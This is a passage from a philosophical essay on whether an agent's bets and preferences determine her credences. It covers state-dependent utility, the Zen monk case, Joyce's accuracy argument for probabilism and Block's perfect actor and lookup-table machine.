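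Rosa's choices are also faultless. Her prices for a bet on rain and a bet on no rain add up to $1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her. Given how she values money, it is rational for her to bet like an ordinary bettor whose credence in rain is 2/3. But if the forecast gives an even chance of rain, it would be irrational for her to have that credence.

### How the factors cancel

The same thing can happen with any number of states. Let p(s) be an agent's credence in state s, and u(x, s) the utility of getting outcome x in that state. Choose any positive factor k(s) for each state, and let K be the sum of the products p(s)k(s). Then replace her credences and utilities with

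q(s) = p(s)k(s) / K  and  v(x, s) = u(x, s) / k(s)

Dividing by K makes the new credences add up to 1. When we multiply credence by utility, k(s) cancels, so q(s)v(x, s) = p(s)u(x, s)/K. The expected utility of every act is therefore 1/K times what it was, and since K is the same for all acts, their order stays the same. In the observer's description of Rosa, k(s) is 2 for rain and 1 for no rain, so K is 1.5.

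Different assumptions about how much a dollar is worth to Rosa in each kind of weather would give different credences. Her bets fit a credence of 0.9 in rain if a dollar is worth about 1.1 to her in rain and 5 in dry weather. With suitable values, they fit any credence except 0 and 1, which her choices rule out because she cares about dollars in both kinds of weather.

Eriksson and Hájek credit the philosopher James Joyce with a more general version of the trick, in which the new numbers needn't be probabilities. If we multiply Rosa's credences in rain and in no rain by 1.6 and divide her utilities by 1.6, each product stays the same. Her credences are now both 0.8, like Ida's. Zynda had to change the decision rule to fit such credences to ordinary preferences, but here changing the utilities is enough.

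The two descriptions are of different states of mind, not the same credences on two scales. For two descriptions to differ only in scale, the test that Elliott proposes in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* requires a fixed way of translating each credence. Rosa has a credence of 1/2 in rain and also in no rain, but the observer's description turns one into 2/3 and the other into 1/3, so 1/2 has no fixed translation.

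### The man whose wife needs an operation

The economist Robert Aumann put this problem to Savage in a letter, later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His example is a man whose wife is gravely ill and faces a dangerous operation. In Baccelli's version, in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), the man, Mr Smith, is a surgeon, and his wife asks a decision theorist to work out his opinion of her chances from his bets. Baccelli considers four ways the prospect of her death might affect how he values money.

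If Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much without his wife, he is like Rosa. He thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, but he bets as if his credence were 2/3. If nothing at all would matter to him without her, he won't pay a cent for a bet on her death, and the decision theorist will report that he is certain she will live. Such bets can't distinguish an event he thinks impossible from one after which he wouldn't care about money. Whether he would enjoy things half as much or not at all, his preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, so checking those conditions wouldn't reveal the error.

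His preferences can also break the conditions. Suppose he would become cautious as a widower, so that the utility of x dollars is x if she lives but √x if she dies. His credence that she will die is 0.5, and his credence that she will live and be home within a week is 0.1. With a prize of $100, he would rather bet on her being home within a week, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. On Savage's definition of "more probable", which event is more probable would then depend on the prize.

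Or he might renounce the world if she died and regard money as a burden. He would then prefer a bet on a contradiction to a bet on her death, because the first bet could never pay him. If we read his credences off these choices, we would conclude that he thinks her death less likely than a contradiction.

Baccelli concludes that we can safely infer very little from an agent's preferences, even when she meets all of Savage's conditions. If she cares which prize she gets should some event happen, we can infer that her credence in that event isn't zero, but not which of two such events she thinks is more likely.

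According to Baccelli, Savage replied to Aumann that the example misdescribes the outcomes. Mr Smith would receive either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and these are different outcomes that can have different utilities. This is a sensible way to describe what he cares about, but it causes a problem for Savage's theory, in which every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. One of the acts would have to give Mr Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation failed. Nobody could offer him that, and it is hard to see what it would mean to be disposed to choose it. If we leave such acts out, no outcome can occur both in a state where his wife lives and in one where she dies, so we can't compare a bet on her survival with a bet on her death that has the same prize.

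*Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) makes a related objection about risks to the agent's own life. Savage's theory assumes that the same outcomes are available in every state, which makes no sense if the agent is dead in some states.

### Dollars and yen

A behaviourist might reply that "credence" means the probability we get by treating prizes as equally valuable in every state, so Rosa's credence in rain would be 2/3 by definition. *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, gives an example that makes this hard to accept.

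Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. An agent is indifferent between three bets, each paying $1 at a different one of these rates and nothing at the other two. If a dollar is worth the same to her at all three rates, she must think the rates equally likely. But the same bets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen respectively. If a yen is instead worth the same to her at all three rates, and twice as many yen are worth twice as much, she must think the lower rates more likely, since otherwise she would prefer a bet with a larger yen prize.

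| Exchange rate | Prize in dollars | Prize in yen | Credence if dollars are constant | Credence if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 = 100 yen | 1 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| $1 = 125 yen | 1 | 125 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| $1 = 150 yen | 1 | 150 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

The agent's choices are the same in both columns. The number of yen that a dollar buys depends on the state, so dollars and yen can't both have a constant value for her, and perhaps neither does. The proposed definition therefore assigns her a credence only relative to a currency. If she does all her shopping in Chicago, we might have a good reason to choose dollars. But that is a reason to think that dollars have a constant value for her, and a strict behaviourist can't appeal to a prior fact about what she values.

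Most decision theorists assume anyway that money is worth the same in every outcome. Baccelli doubts that they can defend this as a harmless simplification, because economists who study insurance routinely allow the utility of money to depend on a person's health. Choices also can't test the assumption, since Rosa would make the same bets whether it is true or false.

### Choices under stated probabilities

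Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed measuring the utilities separately, by asking the agent about lotteries that come with their own probabilities. We might ask Rosa to compare these:

- an even chance of "rain and an extra $1" or "no rain and nothing extra"
- an even chance of "rain and nothing extra" or "no rain and an extra $2"

Because the lotteries specify how likely rain is, her own opinion about tomorrow's weather doesn't matter. She is indifferent, which indicates that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her in the rain. She is also indifferent between a real bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $2 if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is c, then c × 2 = (1 − c) × 2, so c is 0.5.

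The method requires the agent to value money in the same way in both sets of answers. It would give us Mr Smith's credence if his wife's death would leave him downhearted, cautious or ascetic. If he wouldn't care about money at all after her death, the method still wouldn't give us a number, but it would show that this is why he refuses to bet on her death.

If every lottery gives rain the same probability, we have to assume that Rosa weighs the rain by exactly that probability, or the factors could cancel as before. Karni and Schmeidler therefore also need her to rank lotteries with different probabilities of rain, including probabilities of 0 and 1. Mr Smith, for example, must rank "$100 and the operation has succeeded" against "$0 and the operation has failed". He surely has a preference, but to rank them he has to treat his wife's survival as certain in one option and her death as certain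 in the other. Baccelli calls such comparisons "impossible choices". No one ever acts on two conflicting sets of beliefs at once, so a strict behaviourist can't use these comparisons, though someone who thinks of preferences as attitudes can.

### Agents who can influence the outcome

Some people can choose between outcomes like these. Suppose a manager decides whether her assistant gets a promotion, and we offer her $500 to refuse it. If she refuses, she would rather have the money without the promotion than the promotion without the money. Economists call her situation moral hazard, a term from insurance, where generous cover against fire may make a householder careless. Moral hazard usually makes credences harder to measure. The economist Jacques Drèze gave the example of an archer who will miss on purpose if he has bet on missing. But Drèze and Karni both argued that when agents can influence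 events, their choices can reveal their credences even if utility depends on the state.

According to Drèze and Rustichini's survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, an agent's choices don't identify her credences when she has no influence on events. To identify them, we need either hypothetical preferences or moral hazard, where she can influence events. In their theory, an agent with influence has a set of probabilities that she could bring about, and she evaluates each bet by the probability that makes the bet most valuable. Baccelli's *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019) compares Drèze's approach with Karni's. Drèze doesn't need to observe what the agent does to influence events, but he relies on lotteries with known probabilities and assumes that exerting influence is no burden to her. Karni doesn't use the lotteries and allows for such burdens,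 but he has to observe her actions.

Both methods rely on choices, so a strict behaviourist may use them, but they don't cover enough cases. For example, Rosa can't change the weather, and Mr Smith isn't performing the operation.

Even if an agent has some influence over which outcome occurs, that may not be enough to reveal his credences, as a counterexample of Baccelli's shows. We can apply it to a groundsman who can make it more or less likely that a cup match will go ahead. He thinks that, whatever he does, each side is equally likely to win if the match is played. An extra dollar has a utility of 1 for him whatever happens. His bets would be the same if he thought the away side three times as likely to win as the home side, and a dollar had a utility of 2 after a home win, 1 if there was no match and 2/3 after an away win. His influence over whether the match takes place therefore doesn't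 help us work out which side he expects to win.

Hidden influence can also mislead an observer. Suppose that a manager can secretly set the chance of a colleague's promotion anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, doesn't care about the promotion itself and values every dollar equally. If she is offered only one bet, she will pay up to $0.75 for it, whether it pays $1 if the colleague is promoted or $1 if not. Her prices for the two bets add up to more than $1, as Ida's did, although her credences are coherent. Baccelli proves that an agent with free and hidden influence of this sort bets exactly like an optimist who has no influence but judges every bet by the most favourable of a range of probabilities.

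### Evidence other than choices

The easiest way to find out what Rosa thinks about the weather is to ask her. If she is as confident of rain as of no rain, and the two credences add up to 1, then each is 0.5, regardless of how she values money. We could also consider the forecast she has heard and apply Lewis's Principle of Charity.

Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, distinguishes *epistemic* approaches, which explain the numbers by relations among beliefs, such as comparisons of confidence, from decision-theoretic approaches, which appeal to the way beliefs and desires produce preferences. He generally favours the latter, because Bayesian theories assume that credences have more numerical structure than the usual epistemic approaches can easily explain. But this is a view about what the numbers mean, so someone who holds it can still accept Rosa's word as evidence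 of her credence.

A strict behaviourist can't take her comparison of confidence as basic, since it is a state of mind. He can count her *saying* that rain is no more likely than not, just as Ryle counted the skater's warnings. But then he has to explain why her answer determines which credence she has, out of the many that fit her bets. The natural explanation is that she is saying what she believes.

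He could instead give up on separating credence from utility. Baccelli describes a group of theories that keep only their product for each state and prize, which is enough for much of what economists want to predict. For each dollar at stake, Rosa's product is 1 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't, and those two numbers determine all her bets on the weather. They don't help someone who wants to know how likely she thinks rain is, just as Mr Smith's bets wouldn't help his wife decide whether to have the operation.

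## The monk who has beliefs but no preferences

Mr Smith's bets don't show how likely he thinks his wife is to survive, but he does want her to live. An agent with beliefs and no preferences is a harder case for anyone who ties credence to preference. Philosophers developed it from older examples of creatures whose sensations or beliefs never show in their behaviour.

### Pain that never shows

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) attacked logical behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about mental events is really talk about actual and possible behaviour. By then few philosophers thought that anyone could translate every statement about pain into statements about wincing and groaning, but many still held that it follows from the meaning of "pain" that people in pain normally behave in certain ways.

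Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They dislike pain as much as anyone does and will admit to being in pain in a pleasant voice, but they think it is important not to show it. A behaviourist might point out that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the language and sharing the adults' beliefs. He then imagines the "X-worlders", who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder in pain may still think that he will scream if it lasts another minute, and that he mustn't because he would disgrace his family.

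If the X-worlders are possible, someone's being in pain implies nothing about behaviour, not even about what people normally do. Putnam compares pain with a disease. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms, but after discovering the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The word had always stood for whatever normally causes the symptoms. Putnam thinks that pain is likewise a normal cause of wincing, and that a cause isn't made up of its effects.

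The lecture notes *Some objections to behaviorism* raise the question of why an imaginary case should count against behaviourism about us, since we aren't super-spartans. It counts because behaviourists were making a claim about what pain is, or what the word means, and such a claim covers possible creatures as well as actual ones. A behaviourist could claim only that human pain goes along with dispositions to wince, but that is an ordinary generalisation about people, and the argument from acting to believing needs something stronger.

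Another reply is that the story is untestable, because nobody could tell an X-worlder from someone who feels no pain. Putnam agrees that nobody could tell them apart by overt behaviour, but says we could also examine their brains. Suppose that human brains give off waves which a simple code turns into English sentences, and that the sentences match what people are thinking. If the same code works on the waves from X-worlders' brains, and the sentences are about unbearable pain, the best explanation is that they are in pain. In the same way, we infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that there is cadmium in the sun, although nobody has gone there to test a sample.

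A better behaviourist reply is that the X-worlders are still disposed to scream, since they would scream if they lost their convictions. That may be true, but then the definition of pain has to mention convictions, and this raises the same difficulty as the case of the man and his umbrella.

### Believers that cannot act

Galen Strawson's weather watchers, in *Mental Reality* (1994), lack even that disposition. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs, hopes and desires, but their bodies give them no way to act on any of these. A watcher may be confident of rain and hope for sun, but no change in its beliefs would make it move.

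Whether the watchers would act on their beliefs if they could depends on how we imagine making them able to act. We could imagine fitting a watcher with arms connected so that its expectation of rain makes it reach for an umbrella, or connected so that it doesn't. Milligan's *Whimsical Desires*, which defends Strawson's separation of desires from dispositions to act, objects to similar appeals to what someone would do. If we are generous enough about the conditions that trigger a disposition, we can always say that someone with a desire has a disposition to fulfil it, because she would do so if she were able, and we can say the same about beliefs.

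The weather watchers are a problem for anyone who defines credences by dispositions to choose, but much less of a problem for someone who takes preferences to be attitudes, since a watcher can favour one state of affairs over another without being able to bring about either.

### A monk who won't bet

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen Buddhist monk gazing across a valley. He believes that Mount Everest stands on the other side and that K2 does not, but he is indifferent among all things, so there is no point in asking him to bet on either proposition. The puritan wouldn't bet either, but he wanted to keep his hay dry, and that preference gave an observer some evidence of his credences. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that if the monk is conceptually possible, he refutes every account that conceptually ties credences to preferences.

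Christensen points out that people already care about some things much less than others, and that we can easily imagine coming to care less and less about more and more things. If this continued until we cared about nothing, it doesn't seem that all our beliefs would vanish along the way. This is a response to those who may doubt that anybody could be so detached, since surely even a monk would prefer an end to suffering to being kicked.

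Elliott, who defends preference-based accounts of credence, is inclined to agree that the monk is possible. He also thinks arguing about it is a waste of effort, because the difficulty doesn't depend on the monk.

### Zee and Zed

Elliott's analysis starts with two monks, Zee and Zed. Suppose Zee has a credence of 0.9 that the mountain across the valley is Everest, and Zed has a credence of 0.4. Neither wants anything, so every outcome has the same utility for both of them, say 5. Somebody offers each a bet that pays a cup of tea if the mountain is Everest and nothing otherwise:

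- for Zee, the expected utility is (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 5) = 5
- for Zed, it is (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 5) = 5

Declining also has a utility of 5, and so does everything else they could do. Adding an attitude to risk wouldn't make their preferences differ, because nobody runs a risk when all the outcomes are equally good. Zee and Zed therefore have the same preferences but different credences. If they are possible, the facts about an agent's preferences at a given time don't always entail the facts about her credences.

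Suppose we rule out Zee and Zed by requiring every agent to care about something. A hermit might still care only about whether he gets soup tonight. He would most like soup whatever the weather, then soup only if it rains, then soup only if it stays dry, and least of all no soup. This ranking fits any credence in rain between 0.5 and 1. Savage would narrow the range by comparing rain with long sequences of coin tosses, but that works only if the hermit has opinions about coin tosses, which he may not have if he has never seen a coin.

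Elliott calls this the problem of the "non-denominational monk" and argues that it arises for nearly every decision theory. Representation theorems typically require that the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes, which excludes Zee and Zed. But even combined with the conditions that guarantee that *some* credences fit her preferences, this requirement isn't normally enough to guarantee that only one set does. For that, the theorems need further assumptions, such as Savage's assumptions that she can rank every assignment of outcomes to states and can divide the states as finely as we like. Critics find these the least plausible of the theorems' conditions, and Elliott quotes the philosopher James Joyce's remark that the methods for getting a unique result are "mostly smoke and mirrors".

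One could reasonably reply that the hermit has no precise credence in rain, so his preferences leave nothing out. But Rosa, the ice-cream seller, did have a precise credence. She thought rain exactly as likely as not, yet her bets on the weather fitted almost any credence.

### Whether anyone claimed otherwise

Elliott accepts that preferences at a time don't entail credences, but he doubts that the main defenders of the preference-based approach ever thought they did. Ramsey says that his method works in suitable circumstances. In the same paper he explains what would happen to someone whose credences broke the laws of probability, so he can't have thought that only people who meet his conditions have credences. Savage called his theory a highly idealised account of a rational person, and recognised that real people violate it. Both men offered a way to measure an agent's credences when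 the agent's preferences are rich enough to fix them, and the preferences of monks and hermits aren't. Walley claimed that beliefs and values entail dispositions to behave, and the monk counts only against the reverse entailment.

This is convincing as history. The clearest exception is Patrick Maher, who held that someone has certain credences and utilities if all her preferences maximise expected utility relative to them. Read literally, this would give Zee a credence of 0.9 and also one of 0.4, since his indifference maximises expected utility either way. Maher's theorem excludes agents without preferences, so he never had to face the question. Elliott suggests that Maher might have answered either that there is no fact about which credence Zee has or that an interpreter should look at other evidence. Elliott finds the second answer more plausible.

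But the historical defence doesn't answer Eriksson and Hájek's challenge. We can accept that scales don't work in orbit and still ask what makes it true that the iron there has a mass of two kilograms. On Elliott's reading, Ramsey and Savage don't tell us what makes it true that Zee has a credence of 0.9.

### What the monks would prefer if they wanted something

Elliott's own answer begins with a gap in Lewis's. Lewis considered both what an agent prefers and how her preferences would change in response to new evidence. That doesn't distinguish the monks, because they would still want nothing whatever they learned. Lewis's principle of charity may not distinguish them either, since they could have lived in the same monastery and seen the same things. If only one credence is reasonable given that evidence, one of the monks is unreasonable, but he still has his credence.

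Elliott keeps the beliefs fixed and varies the desires. He imagines a robot, Robo, with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Each compartment can be in many states, and together they determine what Robo is disposed to do. Different combinations often produce the same dispositions, so nobody can read the state of the belief compartment off Robo's choices. But engineers can hold the belief compartment in one state, run the desire compartment through all its states, and record which preferences result. If two belief states correspond to different credences, their sets of preferences will differ, though they may overlap.

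We can imagine doing the same to the monks, keeping their credences fixed but giving each of them a utility of 1 for tea, 0.9 for water and 0 for nothing. Zee is indifferent between water for certain and a bet that gives tea if the mountain is Everest and nothing otherwise, since the bet has an expected utility of 0.9. For Zed the bet has an expected utility of only 0.4, so he takes the water. The monks' actual preferences are the same, but they would differ if the monks had ordinary desires. Elliott expects this to hold for any decision theory that resembles expected utility theory, and he concludes that an account could define credences entirely by their connection with preferences and still allow for Zen monks.

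Christensen had already raised a difficulty for this kind of answer. A being without preferences might be unable to form any, or might form them only in circumstances that would destroy or change its picture of the world. If wanting tea would disturb Zee's calm and make him doubt his geography, then what he would choose if he wanted tea doesn't show what he believes now.

Elliott's full account can deal with this because it doesn't rely on what would happen to Zee. It identifies a credence of 0.9 with a state, perhaps a brain state, that best fits a certain causal role in typical humans whose minds are working well. Zee may be in that state even if something in him permanently blocks its usual effects, just as Lewis's defective calculator still has a number in its register.

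This seems a good answer to Eriksson and Hájek's example, because their monk is human and other humans act on their beliefs. It is less satisfactory if a whole species is like him. Suppose there are weather watchers that don't even care about the weather. A typical member of the species wants nothing, so it has no state that combines with desires in the right way. One could ask what the watchers' states would do if we added desires, but the answer would depend on how we connected them, as it did with the watchers' arms. One could instead deny that such creatures have credences, but Christensen sees nothing incoherent in a creature that weighs evidence and forms opinions of varying strength without preferring anything to anything else. One might object that a barometer also responds to the world in a graded way and has no beliefs, so a credence must require something more. But that could be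 reasoning, or an understanding of what rain is, and neither obviously requires preferences.

The defence also makes it harder to argue from how people act to what they believe. On Elliott's view, an individual's preferences never strictly entail her credences, even when those preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, and we should expect only strong correlations between the two. Such correlations are enough to measure credences in ordinary cases, but the argument from Savage's theorem to probabilism depends on the claim that the credences that represent an agent's preferences must be the ones she has.

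### The other effects of confidence

The monk's credences have no effect on his preferences, but they could still affect other things about him. Christensen's examples of such effects include fear of an intruder and the placebo effect. He also describes a meteorologist who becomes more confident of rain because her beliefs about the positions of weather systems have changed, and a woman who is sad because she has little confidence she will get a job. An athlete does badly because he doubts he will succeed, and a guest makes a good impression at a party because she is sure people will like her. The last two cases involve behaviour but not choice. The athlete, for instance, doesn't weigh costs and benefits and then decide to perform badly.

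Ramsey said he was interested in belief as a basis of action, so a follower of his might set these examples aside as being about belief in some other sense. Christensen replies that people don't have one state for making decisions and another for their emotional lives. The same confidence that would make a man bet that there is an intruder also frightens him.

The point affects functionalists as well as behaviourists. Suppose having a credence means fitting a large cluster of causal roles. One assignment of credences might then fit a person's choices perfectly, while another fits her choices a little less well but her inferences and emotions much better. The second could be the right one overall. So even when someone's preferences meet the conditions of a representation theorem, the credences the theorem yields may not be hers.

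Elliott agrees that the other roles matter, and that a full account of credence may have to mention all of them. But he argues that the role in preference can still be special. In his toy model, a certain credence has three roles, A, B and C, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. To count as that credence, a state must score at least 4, and no other state may score higher.

| Roles that the state fills | Score | Is it enough? |
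|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6 | Yes |
| A and B | 5 | Yes |
| A and C | 4 | Yes |
| A only | 3 | No |
| B and C | 3 | No |

Filling A is necessary but not sufficient. B and C both count, but neither is essential. Elliott thinks the connection with preferences is like A.

The model shows that the position is consistent, but the weights need a justification. If all three roles had a weight of 2, any two would be enough to make a state a credence, so a credence could have no link to preferences. Elliott first defends unequal weights by appealing to intuition. He can imagine a partial belief that has nothing to do with the placebo effect, but not one that isn't connected with preferences in the right way. He also describes a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as if there were one. We conclude that the child believes in the werewolf, so we give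 more weight to behaviour than to evidence. This example is weaker than Elliott needs, because the child is presumably also terrified, and we might be relying on the fear as much as on the choices.

Elliott's other, stronger reason is about measurement. We say that someone is twice as confident of one thing as of another, or that two people are equally confident, and preferences can justify using numbers in this way. Suppose Zee wants tea, and we assign 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting tea. His bet on Everest is then worth 0.9 to him, and a bet on a proposition in which he had half that credence would be worth 0.45. This gives us a scale from 0 to 1 with meaningful ratios, and we can compare people because the same credence has the same effect on each of them. Neither fear nor sadness provides such an orderly scale. Elliott adds that whatever makes someone's credence 0.6 rather than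 0.5 should also explain why 0.6 is the greater of the two, since it would be surprising if these facts were unrelated.

That makes it likely that preferences belong somewhere in the explanation of what credences are. It doesn't show that they are indispensable, because Neth and others offer another source for the numbers, which is comparisons of confidence. Elliott rejects this approach in other work, but he admits that he hasn't said enough here to persuade anyone who prefers it.

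### Credence as a primitive concept

Eriksson and Hájek instead take the monk as a reason to treat credence as a primitive concept, one that we understand and use without defining it in other terms. We can still hold that credences usually guide bets, respond to evidence and make people afraid, but these claims would describe credences rather than define them. The monk would then not be especially puzzling, because someone could have credences even if they didn't guide his bets.

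Primitivism avoids all the counterexamples, but partly because it is a weak thesis. It doesn't explain why 0.75, and not Zynda's 7.75, is the right number for Nell's confidence in rain. It also makes probabilism harder to defend, because it gives up the premise that connected irrational choices with irrational credences. A primitivist therefore needs an argument for the laws of probability that doesn't depend on action.

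### Accuracy in place of action

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, starts from the idea that beliefs aim at the truth. An outright belief is either right or wrong, but a credence can be closer to the truth or further from it. Joyce compares this with the difference between guessing and estimating. If a baseball player gets five hits, a guess of three is wrong, but as an estimate, three is better than two or nine. An estimate can also be sensible even when it can't be exactly right, such as 3.27 hits.

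If we write 1 for truth and 0 for falsehood, we can treat a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth-value. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain is off by 0.2 if it rains and by 0.8 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which meteorologists use to assess forecasts, is a standard way to score several credences together. It is the average of the squared errors, so a lower score is better. Ida had a credence of 0.8 in rain and also 0.8 in no rain. If it rains, her score is (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.34. The table compares her with someone who has a credence of 0.5 in each, and adds an example of Joyce's in which the credences add up to less than 1.

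| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Ida would have been closer to the truth with credences of 0.5, whatever the weather. Likewise, credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are always more accurate than 0.6 and 0.2. De Finetti had proved that, for scores of this type, any credences that break the laws of probability can be replaced by ones that obey them and have a lower score in every possible case.

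De Finetti used the result in his later method of measuring credences, in which a person receives a dollar, reports some numbers and pays back a penalty equal to their score. Someone who cares only about money would be foolish to report Ida's numbers, but this is again an argument about what is profitable to do. Joyce removes the payment and treats the score as a measure of how far credences are from the truth. On his account, Ida's opinions are flawed even if she never bets, because a different set of opinions would be more accurate in every possible case.

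### What the accuracy argument assumes

The argument depends on how we measure distance from the truth. If we average the errors without squaring them, Ida's average error is 0.5 whether or not it rains, the same as for someone with credences of 0.5. No credences that obey the laws of probability would have a smaller average error than hers in both cases.

Joyce therefore can't just pick the Brier score because it gives the result he wants. He states six conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, and proves that on any measure that meets them, for any credences that break the laws of probability, some that obey them are more accurate in every case. Some of the conditions are hard to dispute, such as the condition that moving one credence closer to the truth, while leaving the others alone, must reduce inaccuracy. This rules out calibration, a measure on which someone's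 credences are perfect if half of the propositions to which she gives 0.5 are true, 90% of those to which she gives 0.9 are true, and so on. If two of four propositions are true, a person who gives 0.5 to all four is perfectly calibrated. She gets a better score than someone who is certain of both truths, certain that one of the others is false and 0.9 confident that the last is false, though the second person is much closer to the truth.

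Other conditions are more controversial. One requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either. This rules out the plain average of errors as a measure of inaccuracy. Credences of 0.65 in rain and 0.65 in no rain are halfway between Ida's credences and 0.5 in each, and all three sets have an average error of 0.5. Joyce defends the condition by describing an absurd case in which someone raises her confidence in two propositions and becomes less accurate, then raises it again by the same amounts and regains her original accuracy. But this can't happen on the plain average, because her accuracy wouldn't fall after the first increase. Maher contends in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them.

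The plain average is also suspect for an independent reason. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain has an expected average error of 0.48. If she became certain of rain, her expected average error, by her present credences, would fall to 0.4. A measure on which moderately confident people should expect to gain by becoming certain doesn't look like a measure of accuracy. This helps Joyce, but it relies on expectations, and he warns against assuming that rational people minimise expected inaccuracy because, as he says, expectations make sense only for people whose credences already obey the laws of probability.

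The argument also assumes that accuracy matters more than any competing value. Veritism about credences is roughly the view that their epistemic value comes down to their accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, even someone who rejects veritism can agree that *if* it is true, so is probabilism. Joyce allows that we also want opinions to be informative and well justified. Someone who thinks credences should above all fit the evidence could accept his theorem and still deny that an inaccurate set of credences is always irrational. The hard case is again an agent who can't tell whether a long formula is a logical truth. If she has a credence of 0.5 in the formula and 0.5 in its negation, then in every consistent case she is less accurate than she could be, but she has no way of knowing whether to raise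 or lower her credence in the formula.

Joyce also assumes that every proposition is either true or false. *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) drops this assumption and shows that his reasoning then leads to the more general rule that rational credences are weighted averages of the possible assignments of truth-values.

None of these assumptions is about what anyone would choose, so the argument can apply to the monks. It can apply even though a monk who is indifferent among all things doesn't care whether his credences are accurate. Joyce describes a rational believer as a kind of "accuracy miser", who strives to be close to the truth, but he leaves open why believers are answerable to the truth. Some philosophers think this is an obligation on everyone who has beliefs, and others that an attitude is a belief only if its success depends on its being true. On either view,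 Zed's credences can be defective by a standard he has no wish to meet.

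## The actor and the machine that behave as if they believed

Zee's confidence about the mountain makes no difference to what he chooses. Someone else might choose exactly as a confident person would without being confident. If that is possible, it threatens the argument from acting to believing, which infers the credence from the dispositions to act.

### An actor who never drops the act

Putnam's super-spartans feel pain and hide it. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), points out that we can just as easily imagine perfect pretenders, who wince and groan but feel nothing, so no disposition to behave is sufficient for pain. Block traces this to Chisholm and Geach's objection. A person in pain with ordinary desires will behave the same way as a person without pain who wants above all to seem to be in pain.

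A person could also act as if she had a credence she lacks. Suppose Clara has a credence of 0.1 in rain but wants people to think it is 0.8. She carries an umbrella, warns her friends and pays £0.80 for a bet that pays £1 if it rains. Given her actual credence, the bet is worth only £0.10 to her, so she expects to lose £0.70 for every pound of the prize. If she values every pound equally, and seeming confident is worth £700 to her, she will stop pretending when the prize goes above £1,000. She will also stop when she thinks nobody is watching.

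An ordinary actor doesn't have all the believer's dispositions. If someone offers a bet that costs £1,500 and pays £2,000, a person with a credence of 0.8 will buy it and Clara won't. According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, most behaviourists have claimed only that two people in different states of mind must differ somewhere in their dispositions to behave, in a way others could discover. Clara is consistent with that claim, as is any other actor who would stop pretending if enough money were at stake.

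No reward would make Block's perfect actor drop her act, because she gives infinite weight to seeming to believe. If she also thinks that someone might always be watching, she keeps up the act when she is alone. One objection to stories like this, from a Royal Institute of Philosophy essay, is that a pretence kept up everywhere would no longer be a pretence but "a way of life". That may be right, but the example doesn't depend on calling her behaviour a pretence. If Clara were like this, she could still think, each time she paid for a bet on rain, that she had thrown her money away, and feel no surprise when the day stayed dry. In that case she wouldn't be confident of rain.

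Clara's performance does depend on her having a mind, since she needs beliefs about what a confident person would do and an extraordinary desire. A behaviourist who defines beliefs and desires together can treat her like Vera and Otto, as someone whose behaviour fits more than one combination of the two. He needn't admit that something with no beliefs could behave like a believer. Block similarly concedes that anything that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to need intelligence to do it, where intelligence means having thought or reason.

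### Block's machine

Block's next example is a machine that behaves intelligently but isn't pretending, because it has no desires. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removes the judge and considers a stronger definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person and a clever person who always plays dumb both have this capacity, so neither is a counterexample.

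People can type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour. To build the machine, a huge team of programmers stores every such sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, chooses one and types its fourth.

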